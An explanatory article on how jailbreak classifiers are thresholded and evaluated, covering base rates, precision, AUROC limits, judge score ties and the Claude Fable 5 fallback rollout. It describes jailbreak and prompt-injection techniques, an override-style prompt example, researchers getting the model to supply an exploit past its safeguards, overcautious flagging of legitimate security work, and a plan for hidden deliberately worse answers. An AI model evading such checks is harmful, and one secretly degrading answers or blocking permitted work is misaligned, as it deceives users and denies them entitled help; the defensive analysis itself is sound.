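# Thresholds and two-stage detection in jailbreak classifiers

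## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a large language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. Refusal training does not stop every jailbreak, so many developers add a separate check. A jailbreak classifier is one such check. It is a model or rule that scores each prompt, or each prompt together with the model's reply, for how likely it is to seek or contain forbidden help. The service's operator sets a threshold, and the classifier flags every input that scores above it. The service may then refuse, send the input to a more careful check, or just keep a record.

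A jailbreak classifier can let a harmful input through (a missed attack) or flag a harmless one (a false alarm). Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The percentages that describe this tradeoff depend heavily on what the evaluator counted as harmful and on how common harmful inputs were in the test, so two classifiers with the same published figures can behave very differently in deployment.

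### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier checks the prompt before it reaches the model, and an output classifier checks the reply before it reaches the user. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) write this system as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt, the inner filter is the input classifier and the outer filter is the output classifier. An attack succeeds only if it gets past both filters and the reply still serves the harmful goal.

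Filters on prompts and filters on replies catch different attacks. Xin and colleagues ran a range of known attacks on GPT-4-Turbo and checked the prompts and replies with OpenAI's moderation service. For an attack that disguises the request as a programming task, the service flagged 1% of the prompts and 53% of the replies. For an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works, the service flagged 61% of the prompts and 16% of the replies. The 16% figure is low partly because the replies include refusals, which contain no harmful content for an output filter to flag.

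An exchange classifier judges a reply together with the prompt that led to it. This helps because some replies look harmless on their own, for instance when the prompt has set up a code for the model to answer in. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier that Anthropic built, which reads the prompt first and then follows the reply in batches of tokens as the model generates it. Anthropic invited people to attack the system and compared it with an older one that had separate input and output classifiers. The attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which cost about 50% more to run. The older system's rate would have produced about four in 226,000 queries, so chance could explain much of the difference. Search times also suggest that the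 exchange classifier is harder to break, though they come from very few cases. The one attack on it that worked on every target question took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for four such attacks on the older system.

If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a classifier can check that reasoning too. *TRACE* (2026) tests 18 guard models separately on the prompt, the reasoning trace and the final response.

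### Types of classifier, from cheap to expensive

A pattern rule searches the text for fixed phrases. It uses the least compute of any classifier, almost none, but an attacker can often defeat it by rewording the text.

A probe takes almost as little computation. It is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. The model computes these numbers anyway while it processes the prompt, so the only added computation is the probe's own. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of that of the language-model classifiers they compared them with. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) repeats an earlier estimate that probes use about a million times less computation. The ratio depends on which language model is used for comparison. Probes need access to the model's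 internals, so a company that only rents a model through an interface cannot use them. Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

Small text classifiers run as separate programs. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) turns the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then applies logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to those numbers. This took about 38 milliseconds on a modest graphics processor, nearly all of it for the first step, but one request in a hundred took more than 325 milliseconds from end to end. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, which has 86 million parameters, takes 92 milliseconds on a faster processor, and the 22-million-parameter version takes 19. *GLiGuard* (2026), with 300 million parameters, has a reported time of 26 milliseconds, though some guards many times its size score higher on the benchmarks in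 its paper.

Fine-tuned guard models are language models, usually with several billion parameters, that developers have trained further to give safety verdicts. *RealGuard* (2026) lists latencies of 29 milliseconds for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 62 milliseconds for the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. The 8-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before the verdict, takes 792 milliseconds.

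A general-purpose language model instructed to classify the input is at the top of the range. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), such models took between 1.5 and 5.9 seconds per prompt, and the slowest was not the most accurate. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every interaction using a model as capable as the one it protects could double the cost of the service.

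These timings come from different machines and test set-ups, so they are not directly comparable. For example, a guard model with 8 billion parameters does not really need less compute than a classifier with 86 million, even though the reported times are 29 and 92 milliseconds. But the gap between a probe and a prompted language model is too large for hardware differences to explain. This is why some services build a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute decides which inputs a more compute-intensive one examines.

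### Request, attempt, success

Labels in this field often don't distinguish between harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and successful jailbreaks. A harmful request asks for forbidden help, sometimes bluntly. A jailbreak attempt tries to get around the model's safeguards. A successful jailbreak gets the forbidden help.

Definitions of a jailbreak attempt differ. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) defines a jailbreak as a harmful request inside some framing, such as a role-play, that leaves the harmful intent unchanged, so every attempt contains a harmful request. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 labels a prompt malicious if it explicitly tries to override the model's earlier instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful or the trick is likely to work. Meta's malicious class therefore includes a prompt telling a customer-service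 bot to forget its instructions and talk like a pirate, but not a plain question about how to poison a neighbour.

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are positive, and recall is the share of positive inputs that the classifier flags, so both depend on what the evaluator counts as positive. Xin and colleagues tested filters on 417 harmful prompts and 417 benign prompts on matching topics, none of them a jailbreak. With harmful prompts counted as positive, Llama Guard had a recall of 96% and a precision of 94%. If the evaluator counted only jailbreak attempts as positive, the same flags would all be false alarms. Precision would be zero, and recall would be undefined because the set would contain no positives.

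The first version of Prompt Guard did worst in the same test. It flagged essentially everything, which gave it a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. Xin and colleagues had added its "jailbreak" score to its "injection" score, and Meta later dropped the "injection" label as too broad to be useful. The mismatch between that label and what the test measured probably explains part of the poor result.

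Counting only successful jailbreaks as positives makes a larger difference still. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) uses a set of 330 replies that GPT-4o mini gave to eight kinds of attack. Although the set leaves out refusals, humans labelled only 73 of the replies as successful jailbreaks. A classifier that flagged all 330 prompts would have a precision of 100% if attempts count as positives and 22% if only successes do. A classifier that flagged just the 73 would have a recall of 22% on attempts and 100% on successes. Success is also an odd label for an input classifier because it depends on the model behind the classifier, so the label for the same prompt can change when a more robust model is used.

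Researchers also disagree on what counts as a successful jailbreak. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes between a policy violation, the absence of a refusal, useful assistance toward the prohibited goal, and demonstrated completion of the task. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) counts a reply as a success only if it is relevant to the harmful goal and gives detailed, accurate guidance. Mu counts partial successes as positive for one of the two datasets in the comparison.

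People also disagree about which requests are harmful. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rechecked prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. They kept the original label on 72.5% of prompts, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common on adversarial prompts (18.7%) than on ordinary ones (7.0%). A false-positive rate based on such labels will count some correct flags as errors, especially on the adversarial prompts that jailbreak classifiers are meant to catch.

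From here on, a "positive" is a harmful input, meaning one that seeks or contains forbidden help, whether or not it uses a jailbreak and whether or not the model would have complied.

### From score to decision

Kramár and colleagues write a probe's decision as a formula. The probe flags an input if

σ(f(X) + b) > τ

where X stands for the activations, f for the probe, b for a constant fixed in training and τ for the threshold. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If f(X) + b comes to 2, the score is 0.88, so the probe flags the input at a threshold of 0.8 and allows it at 0.9.

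A threshold's value means little apart from the classifier it belongs to. Xin and colleagues used 0.99 for Prompt Guard and 0.25 for GradSafe, whose score measures the similarity of two gradients, so the lower number doesn't mean that GradSafe was stricter. Some classifiers have no threshold to adjust. The prompted language model that Kramár and colleagues tested returns a verdict, and only the wording of its instruction can be changed (they tried eight other wordings and saw no significant improvement). Such a model can instead be asked for a rating, as when Xin and colleagues had GPT-4 grade replies from 1 to 10.

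### One day of traffic

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The base rate, the share of inputs that are harmful, is then 0.1%. These numbers and the classifier's results below are invented. Public datasets have much higher base rates. For example, JailbreakDB, which the survey *SoK* (2025) introduced, holds 445,752 jailbreak prompts and 1,094,122 benign ones, a base rate of about 29%.

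Suppose that at some threshold the classifier flags 900 of the harmful prompts and 9,990 of the benign ones. Every prompt then falls into one of four cells.

| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Benign | 9,990 (false positives) | 989,010 (true negatives) | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The usual measures are ratios of these cells:

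- Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags: 900 / 1,000 = 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags: 9,990 / 999,000 = 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful: 900 / 10,890 = 8.3%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equals twice the true positives divided by the same number plus both kinds of error: 1,800 / (1,800 + 9,990 + 100) = 15%.

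This classifier has a false-positive rate of 1% but a precision of only 8.3% on the same traffic. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags, while precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. Benign inputs so outnumber attacks that flagging 1% of them produces far more false alarms than caught attacks. Precision falls as harmful inputs become rarer, and F1 falls with it. On a test set that was half harmful, the same classifier would have an F1 of 94%.

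Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading here. The classifier's accuracy is (900 + 989,010) / 1,000,000 = 99.0%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 99.9%. Accuracy can also mislead when positives are less rare. On Mu's 330 replies, the automated judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench had an accuracy of 85.5% but a precision of only 64.7%. Those figures are consistent with a judge that found 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly counted 30 failures as successes. Calling every reply a failure would have given an accuracy of 78%.

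### Measures across all thresholds

A classifier's operating point is its recall and false-positive rate at one threshold, which are 90% and 1% in the example. Lowering the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom traces out the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. The example threshold gives the point (0.01, 0.90). The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same range of thresholds, and the example threshold gives the point (0.90, 0.083) on that curve.

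AUROC is the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random benign one. If two harmful inputs score 0.9 and 0.6 and two benign ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing classifiers but rather poor for predicting how any of them will perform in service. On Meta's private English benchmark, the first Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.987 and the 86-million-parameter version of its successor had 0.998, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the older model's recall was 21.2% and the newer one's was 97.5%. If those rates held for the example service, both models would raise 9,990 false alarms a day, but the older one would catch 212 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and the newer one 975.

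AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A calibrated score can also be read as a probability, so if 500 inputs score about 0.8, about 400 of them are harmful. A classifier can rank inputs perfectly and still be badly calibrated, and calibration on one mix of inputs does not carry over to another. On a set that is half harmful, a calibrated score of 0.8 means four harmful inputs for every benign one. In the example traffic, benign prompts outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. If the harmful and benign prompts are otherwise like those in the set, the same score means 4 harmful inputs for every 999 benign ones, a probability of about 0.4%.

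## How precision and recall change as the threshold moves

The base rate π, the recall R and the false-positive rate F together determine precision. Of N inputs, πN are harmful, and the classifier flags RπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are benign, and it flags F(1 − π)N of those. Precision is the harmful share of all the flags, and N cancels out:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

With a base rate of 0.001, a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, precision is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999) = 8.3%, which matches the earlier count of one day's traffic.

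The same relation is easier to use in the form of odds. Among flagged inputs, the ratio of harmful to benign is

π / (1 − π) × R / F

The example traffic has one harmful prompt for every 999 benign ones. A flag from a classifier with R/F = 90 raises the odds that a prompt is harmful to 90 to 999. For half of the flags to be correct, R/F would have to reach 999, which requires a false-positive rate of about 0.1% or lower because recall can't exceed 100%. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 1% can't have a precision above 9.1% on this traffic, even if it catches every attack.

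Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He concluded that, on reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in the software's performance.

### What raising the threshold does

Raising the threshold can only remove flags. Every input that scores above 0.8 also scores above 0.5, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.8 flags a subset of what it would flag at 0.5. The threshold doesn't affect the total number of harmful inputs, so recall can only fall or stay the same. The same is true of the false-positive rate.

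Unlike recall, precision can rise as the threshold goes up, because its denominator is the number of flags, which shrinks. Precision rises if the inputs that lose their flags are harmful less often than the flagged inputs as a whole, and it falls if they are harmful more often. It usually rises, because the inputs that lose their flags are the lowest-scoring ones, and lower scores usually mean a lower chance of harm. But if the highest scores belong to benign inputs, a high enough threshold leaves only false alarms.

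### Detector A

Detector A is a hypothetical classifier that needs little enough compute to run on every prompt. The table shows its operating points at four thresholds and the results for the service with 1,000,000 prompts a day, 1,000 of them harmful. The last column shows the precision it would have at the same thresholds on a test set that was half harmful.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Precision on the day's traffic | Precision on a half-harmful test set |
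|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 10% | 980 | 99,900 | 1.0% | 90.7% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 2% | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% | 97.8% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 0.2% | 700 | 1,998 | 25.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 0.02% | 400 | 200 | 66.7% | 99.95% |

Each step down in threshold catches fewer additional harmful prompts and adds more false alarms per catch. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 catches 300 more harmful prompts and adds about 1,800 false alarms, or six per catch. Going from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 90 false alarms per additional catch, and going from 0.5 to 0.2 adds 999. That last figure equals the ratio of benign to harmful prompts in the traffic as a whole, so a prompt that scores between 0.2 and 0.5 is no more likely to be harmful than one picked at random. Whether the earlier steps are worthwhile depends on how bad a missed harmful prompt is for the service compared with a false alarm.

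### Why balanced benchmarks mislead

When half of the test set is harmful, the precision formula reduces to R / (R + F). Detector A's precision on such a set is at least 90.7% at all four thresholds, so an evaluator looking only at precision there would see little reason to avoid a threshold of 0.2. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.95 adds 9 percentage points of precision on the test set but 66 points on the day's traffic.

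F1 is worse, because the threshold with the higher F1 on the test set has the lower F1 on the day's traffic. On the test set, detector A has an F1 of 94% at a threshold of 0.2 and 57% at 0.95. On the day's traffic, its F1 is 2% at 0.2 and 50% at 0.95. An operator who picked the threshold with the best F1 on the balanced test set would choose 0.2 and get 99,900 false alarms a day.

Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on the proportion of harmful prompts, so they carry over from the test set to real traffic as long as the harmful and benign prompts there resemble those in the test. Precision and F1 do depend on that proportion, so they have to be recalculated for real traffic.

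*PIDS-Bench* (2026) includes this calculation for real detectors of prompt injection, an attack that puts unauthorised instructions into the text a model reads. Two fine-tuned detectors ranked injections above benign inputs almost perfectly, with areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.9985 and 0.9979. With 90 benign inputs for every 10 injections, their precision at their chosen thresholds was 89.3% and 81.3%. At 999 benign inputs per injection, it would be 7.0% and 3.8%. These drops match the odds formula with R/F of about 75 for the first detector and 39 for the second. The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on the base rate, so it would shrink at 999 to 1.

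### NVIDIA's perplexity rule

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a library of safety checks, includes a rule that divides a prompt's length by its perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a language model (here GPT-2 Large) predicts a text, so long, predictable prompts get high scores. The documentation, NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, gives these statistics for a dataset that NVIDIA put together from public sources:

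| | Jailbreaks | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 89.79 | 27.11 |
| 25th percentile | 12.90 | 0.46 |
| Median | 47.32 | 2.40 |
| 75th percentile | 116.94 | 18.78 |
| Maximum | 1,380.55 | 3,418.62 |

NVIDIA set the default threshold at 89.79, the mean score of the jailbreaks. This threshold catches 31.19% of jailbreaks, with a false-positive rate of 7.44%. It catches fewer than half because some very high scores pull the mean far above the median. At these rates, it would catch 312 harmful prompts in the example traffic and raise about 74,300 false alarms. Precision would be 0.4%, compared with 81% on a test set where half the prompts are harmful.

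Lowering the threshold to 12.90 would catch three quarters of the jailbreaks, but it would also flag more than a quarter of the other prompts. The highest score in the dataset belongs to a prompt that isn't a jailbreak, so raising the threshold far enough reduces precision to zero. At any threshold between 1,380.55 and 3,418.62, the rule catches no jailbreaks and every flag is a false alarm.

The measured false-positive rate is probably somewhat higher than the true rate, because NVIDIA found a number of mislabelled prompts among the false positives. But the rule is meant for English, and NVIDIA expects far more false positives on other languages and on code.

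A second rule in the same library flags prompts with high perplexity at the beginning or end, which is typical of automated attacks that add machine-optimised text. It caught 49 of 50 such attacks, with a false-positive rate of 0.04%. NVIDIA set the threshold using the scores of the same 50 attacks, which largely guaranteed the high recall but not the low false-positive rate. R/F is about 2,450, compared with about 4 for the other rule, but this result covers only one kind of attack.

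### GuardNet's threshold sweep

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores of three small neural networks and tested different thresholds on 50 synthetic prompts. Raising the threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.65 increased F1 from 0.77 to 0.92. Since raising a threshold only removes flags, the gain must have come from benign prompts with average scores between 0.5 and 0.65. One of the three networks had been trained to favour recall, which probably pushed the averages up.

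The default threshold of 0.5 can be a poor choice even when the scores are informative. The size of the gain from changing it is much less certain. In a set of 50 prompts, a change from 0.77 to 0.92 probably reflects different classifications of about ten prompts, and Neves and colleagues found the best threshold on the same prompts they used to report the result. They also acknowledge partial leakage, because the language model that wrote the test prompts may have reproduced publicly known attacks.

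GuardNet was then tested on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a public benchmark kept out of its training data. Half of the prompts were harmful. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.714, with a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 53%. Flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 0.667. The best threshold also rose from 0.65 to 0.80.

### Crowded scores

When an operator raises the threshold, recall falls by the share of harmful inputs that score between the old threshold and the new one. The false-positive rate falls by the share of benign inputs in the same range. A small adjustment has little effect if few inputs score in that range, but can change both rates substantially if many do.

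Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found an extreme case when they tested MTK, a detector that reads the internal representations of the model it protects. With Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of the prompts in one family of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at a rate of 7.6%. Nearly nine tenths of the family therefore scored within a range that held only 2.2% of the benign prompts. Operators set such a threshold from a limited sample of benign prompts, so chance variation in that sample could determine whether the detector catches 11.4% of these attacks or all of them.

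When a classifier's scores cluster together, much of the threshold range can also become useless. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods for judging whether a jailbreak succeeded, at thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. The paper's own method performed fairly steadily up to 0.75, but the performance of two other methods collapsed above 0.5 because most of their scores were close to zero.

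### Judges that return only a few scores

Language models used as judges often give many inputs exactly the same score. No threshold can separate inputs with equal scores, so the classifier flags all of them or none.

Suppose a judge gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1, and gives 0.9 to 95% of harmful inputs and 3% of benign ones. The operator can flag nothing, flag everything, or flag only the inputs that scored 0.9, which gives a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 3%. If the service can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 1%, the operator has to flag nothing, so recall is zero. The judge's AUROC is still 0.96, because the usual calculation counts a tie between a harmful and a benign input as half a win.

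OpenAI's documentation page *Jailbreak Detection* describes a check in its Guardrails library. A language model reads the conversation and returns a verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1, which the check compares with a threshold (0.7 in the example configuration). OpenAI tested four models on 4,000 conversations, half of them jailbreaks.

| Model | AUROC | Precision at 80% recall | Precision at 90% recall | Precision at 95% recall | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
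|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.994 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.813 | 83.2% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 0% |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.999 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.928 | 96.8% | 96.8% | 50.0% | 0% |

The default model has an AUROC of 0.928, but any threshold strict enough to hold its false-positive rate to 1% misses every jailbreak in the test. Its precision is 96.8% at both 80% and 90% recall, so both figures probably come from the same threshold. On a test set where half the conversations are harmful, that precision with a recall of at least 90% implies a false-positive rate of at least 3%, which may be why the model catches nothing at 1%. At 95% recall, precision drops to 50%, the same as flagging every conversation. The model therefore seems to have only one useful threshold and to flag everything at any looser one. The same calculation gives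 gpt-5-mini a false-positive rate of at least 19% at 95% recall.

OpenAI advises operators who see too many false positives to raise the threshold to 0.8 or 0.9, and adds that smaller models may need higher thresholds. For the two smaller models in this test, any threshold high enough to cut the false positive rate to 1% would also miss every jailbreak. The larger gpt-4.1 does not have this problem, but its median response time is 3.0 seconds, about twice the default model's 1.5. Its near-perfect results may also overstate how well it would do on real traffic. OpenAI produced the benign half of the test by having gpt-4.1 extend harmless prompts into longer dialogues, which probably contain fewer borderline requests.

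Ties may not fully explain the zeros. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, point out that a model's stated confidence is usually confidence in its own verdict. A model that labels a prompt harmless with 95% confidence may return 0.95, which must be converted to 0.05 to serve as a harm score. If some of the smaller models reported confidence this way and the values were left unconverted, benign conversations would have received some of the highest scores. OpenAI's table is consistent with either cause.

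Sun and colleagues counted the thresholds that such confidence values allow. They tested nine language models on three sets of ordinary yes/no questions, none about jailbreaks, for a total of 25 combinations of model and question set. Even after conversion, the stated confidence had between 1 and 13 distinct levels, with a median of 6. In the median combination, 58% of cases shared a single level. These counts treat a confident yes and an equally confident no as the same level, so a threshold on harm alone could have up to twice as many positions, which is still very few.

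Recalibrating the scores doesn't help, because inputs with equal scores still have equal scores afterwards. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six combinations that Sun and colleagues tried. Reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "yes" and "no" did help and needs no extra call, but only two of the nine models exposed those probabilities. Asking ten different questions about each input and combining the answers with a trained formula raised the median number of levels to 228, but this takes ten calls per input and sometimes made strong models' rankings worse.

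Repeated runs on the same prompt can also give different scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when judges rated the quality of replies, their ratings bunched near the top of the scale, often tied, and changed when the same judge rated the same reply again. A classifier with a threshold in the middle of such a bunch could block a prompt on one attempt and allow it on the next.

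If a judge returns only a verdict, an operator has to change its instructions to get a different operating point. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares four versions of a judge's instructions on 10,054 prompts, some benign and some containing indirect prompt injections, where the attacker plants instructions in material the model will read. One version gave a recall of 11% and a false-positive rate of 1.4%, while another gave 93% and 18.9%. Changing the wording was like moving a very coarse threshold. The false-positive rate rose by a larger factor than recall did, so the ratio of recall to false-positive rate (R/F) fell from about 8 to about 5.

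### Why equal AUROC can hide different recall

False-positive rates below 1% cover one hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so this region can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. Yet on the example traffic, detector A's precision is above a few percent only in this region.

Two more invented classifiers, X and Y, have the same AUROC but perform very differently at a low false-positive rate. X gives 1% of benign prompts higher scores than any harmful prompt and the rest lower scores than any harmful prompt. Each harmful prompt therefore outscores 99% of benign prompts, and the AUROC is 0.99. Y ranks 98% of harmful prompts above every benign prompt and the other 2% randomly among the benign ones. Its AUROC is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5, which is also 0.99. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, X catches no harmful prompts and Y catches 98% of them. On the example traffic, X would raise 9,990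 false alarms before it caught its first attack.

Tehabsim and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues' argument that AUROC averages in high false-positive rates at which nobody would run a security system. Both groups recommend reporting recall at a low false-positive rate. In the attack family that MTK mostly missed, the AUROC was 0.942, but recall was 11.4% at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. If the harmful and benign scores had followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would imply a recall of about 73% at the same false-positive rate.

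A very high AUROC does guarantee something. One minus the AUROC is the average share of benign inputs that outscore a harmful one. If that average is small, only a limited number of harmful inputs can have many benign inputs above them. When there are no ties, this means that at a false-positive rate F

recall ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / F

At a false-positive rate of 1%, an AUROC of 0.998 guarantees a recall of at least 80%, and an AUROC of 0.995 guarantees at least 50%, but with an AUROC of 0.99 recall could be zero. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, recall could be zero even with an AUROC of 0.999.

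The results for Meta's Prompt Guard models fit this pattern. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 has a recall well above the 80% guaranteed by its AUROC of 0.998. The 22-million-parameter version has an AUROC of 0.995 and a recall of 88.7%. For the first Prompt Guard, on average 1.3% of benign prompts outscored a harmful one. This is just over the 1% limit, so its AUROC was compatible with its low recall at that false-positive rate. Meta credits the improvement to a new training objective, which penalises certain extreme outputs on benign prompts. As a result, prompts that resemble known attacks reliably get the highest scores, even on kinds of data the model didn't see in training.

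## Choosing a threshold

Detector A catches between 40% and 98% of the harmful prompts in the example traffic and raises between 200 and 99,900 false alarms a day, depending on its threshold. The best threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed attack. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the service does with a flagged input.

### What a flag does

The simplest response to a flag is to refuse. This stops the attack, but a benign user gets no answer. A service can instead send the prompt to a weaker model. A benign user then gets a somewhat worse answer, and an attacker gets whatever help the weaker model would give. The service can also send the prompt to a more careful classifier, which takes more computation and time. If that classifier clears the prompt, the user may notice only a short delay.

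A fourth option is to queue the exchange for a person to read. False alarms then take up staff time. If a reviewer needs two minutes per exchange, detector A's 600 flags a day at a threshold of 0.95 take 20 hours to review. At a threshold of 0.2, its roughly 100,900 flags a day would take about 3,400 hours. If the service sends the reply before someone has read the exchange, review can still lead to a ban, but it comes too late to prevent the harm.

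### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model with unusually strong skills in cybersecurity and biology. Classifiers check each request for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user gets a notice.

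Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively to release the model safely and quickly, and that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests. It said it was cautious because the same question can be useful to a security professional and dangerous from an attacker, and because people who can make money from cyberattacks have a strong motive to get around the safeguards. It also argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better for the user than a refusal.

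According to Anthropic, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure counts sessions rather than requests and includes correct flags, so it is not a false-positive rate. If every session had ten requests and the classifiers flagged each request independently with a probability of 0.5%, about 4.9% of sessions would contain a flag. Some of the fallbacks also had little to do with a threshold, because Anthropic had decided to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 whether or not they looked dangerous.

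People who worked on security had a much worse experience than the average suggests. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* reproduces a complaint from a Reddit user doing software security research, who said all their questions went to Opus 4.8. The blog Rentier Digital logged 42 requests over four days in July, and 29 went to another model. Every session that involved authentication or a security audit triggered the safeguards, while no writing or planning session did. These are anecdotes from annoyed users, but they fit a classifier whose false alarms fall mostly on people doing security work.

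The effect of a flag also depended on how people reached the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that a flag led to an outright refusal for customers using Anthropic's programming interface unless they had enabled the fallback. The testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index.

The strict settings stopped a lot of attacks. One of Anthropic's external partners found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn cyber requests, even when the partner combined them with any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. But *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, despite the safeguards, Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit. The US government responded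 with export controls that took the model off the market for almost three weeks.

Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. The company has since tried to reduce false alarms. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic's later model, Claude Opus 5, falls back less often than Fable 5 and permits everyday defensive work, such as scanning source code for vulnerabilities.

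Another Fable 5 safeguard caused more anger than the fallback. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a plan to give subtly worse answers to prompts that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make this safeguard visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". A hidden false alarm probably harms a user more than a visible one, because the user doesn't know to rephrase the request or distrust the answer.

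### Setting a false-positive budget

A false-positive budget, written α, is the largest share of benign inputs that the operator is willing to flag. The threshold τ is then the 1 − α quantile of the scores that the classifier gives to benign inputs:

τ = Q(1 − α) of the benign scores

Suppose the operator has 10,000 benign prompts and wants to flag at most 1% of them. The operator sorts their scores from highest to lowest and sets the threshold at the 101st score. Exactly 100 prompts then score above the threshold, or fewer if the 100th and 101st scores are tied.

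With a budget of 2%, detector A's threshold would be 0.5, and with a budget of 0.1% it would be 0.95. With a budget of 1%, the best of the four thresholds is 0.8, which uses only a fifth of the budget. Some threshold between 0.5 and 0.8 would probably use the full budget and catch more than 70% of the attacks.

Operators can easily base a false-positive budget on something they know, such as the number of flags that reviewers can handle. Setting the threshold this way also requires only benign prompts, which are much easier to collect than realistic attacks. Anthropic, for example, has calibrated classifiers to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

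The drawback is that the budget doesn't measure how many attacks the classifier catches, so a classifier that catches none can meet any budget.

A small budget can also mean frequent interruptions for heavy users. For someone who sends 50 benign prompts a day, a false-positive rate of 0.2% means a 10% chance of at least one false alarm a day, if the errors are independent. At 2%, the chance is 64%. In practice errors aren't independent, and a service can meet its overall budget while flagging most of what a security researcher asks. To prevent this, an operator needs a separate budget for security questions, measured on its own set of benign prompts.

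### Minimising expected cost

Suppose an input has a probability p of being harmful. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the input has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and allowing it has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

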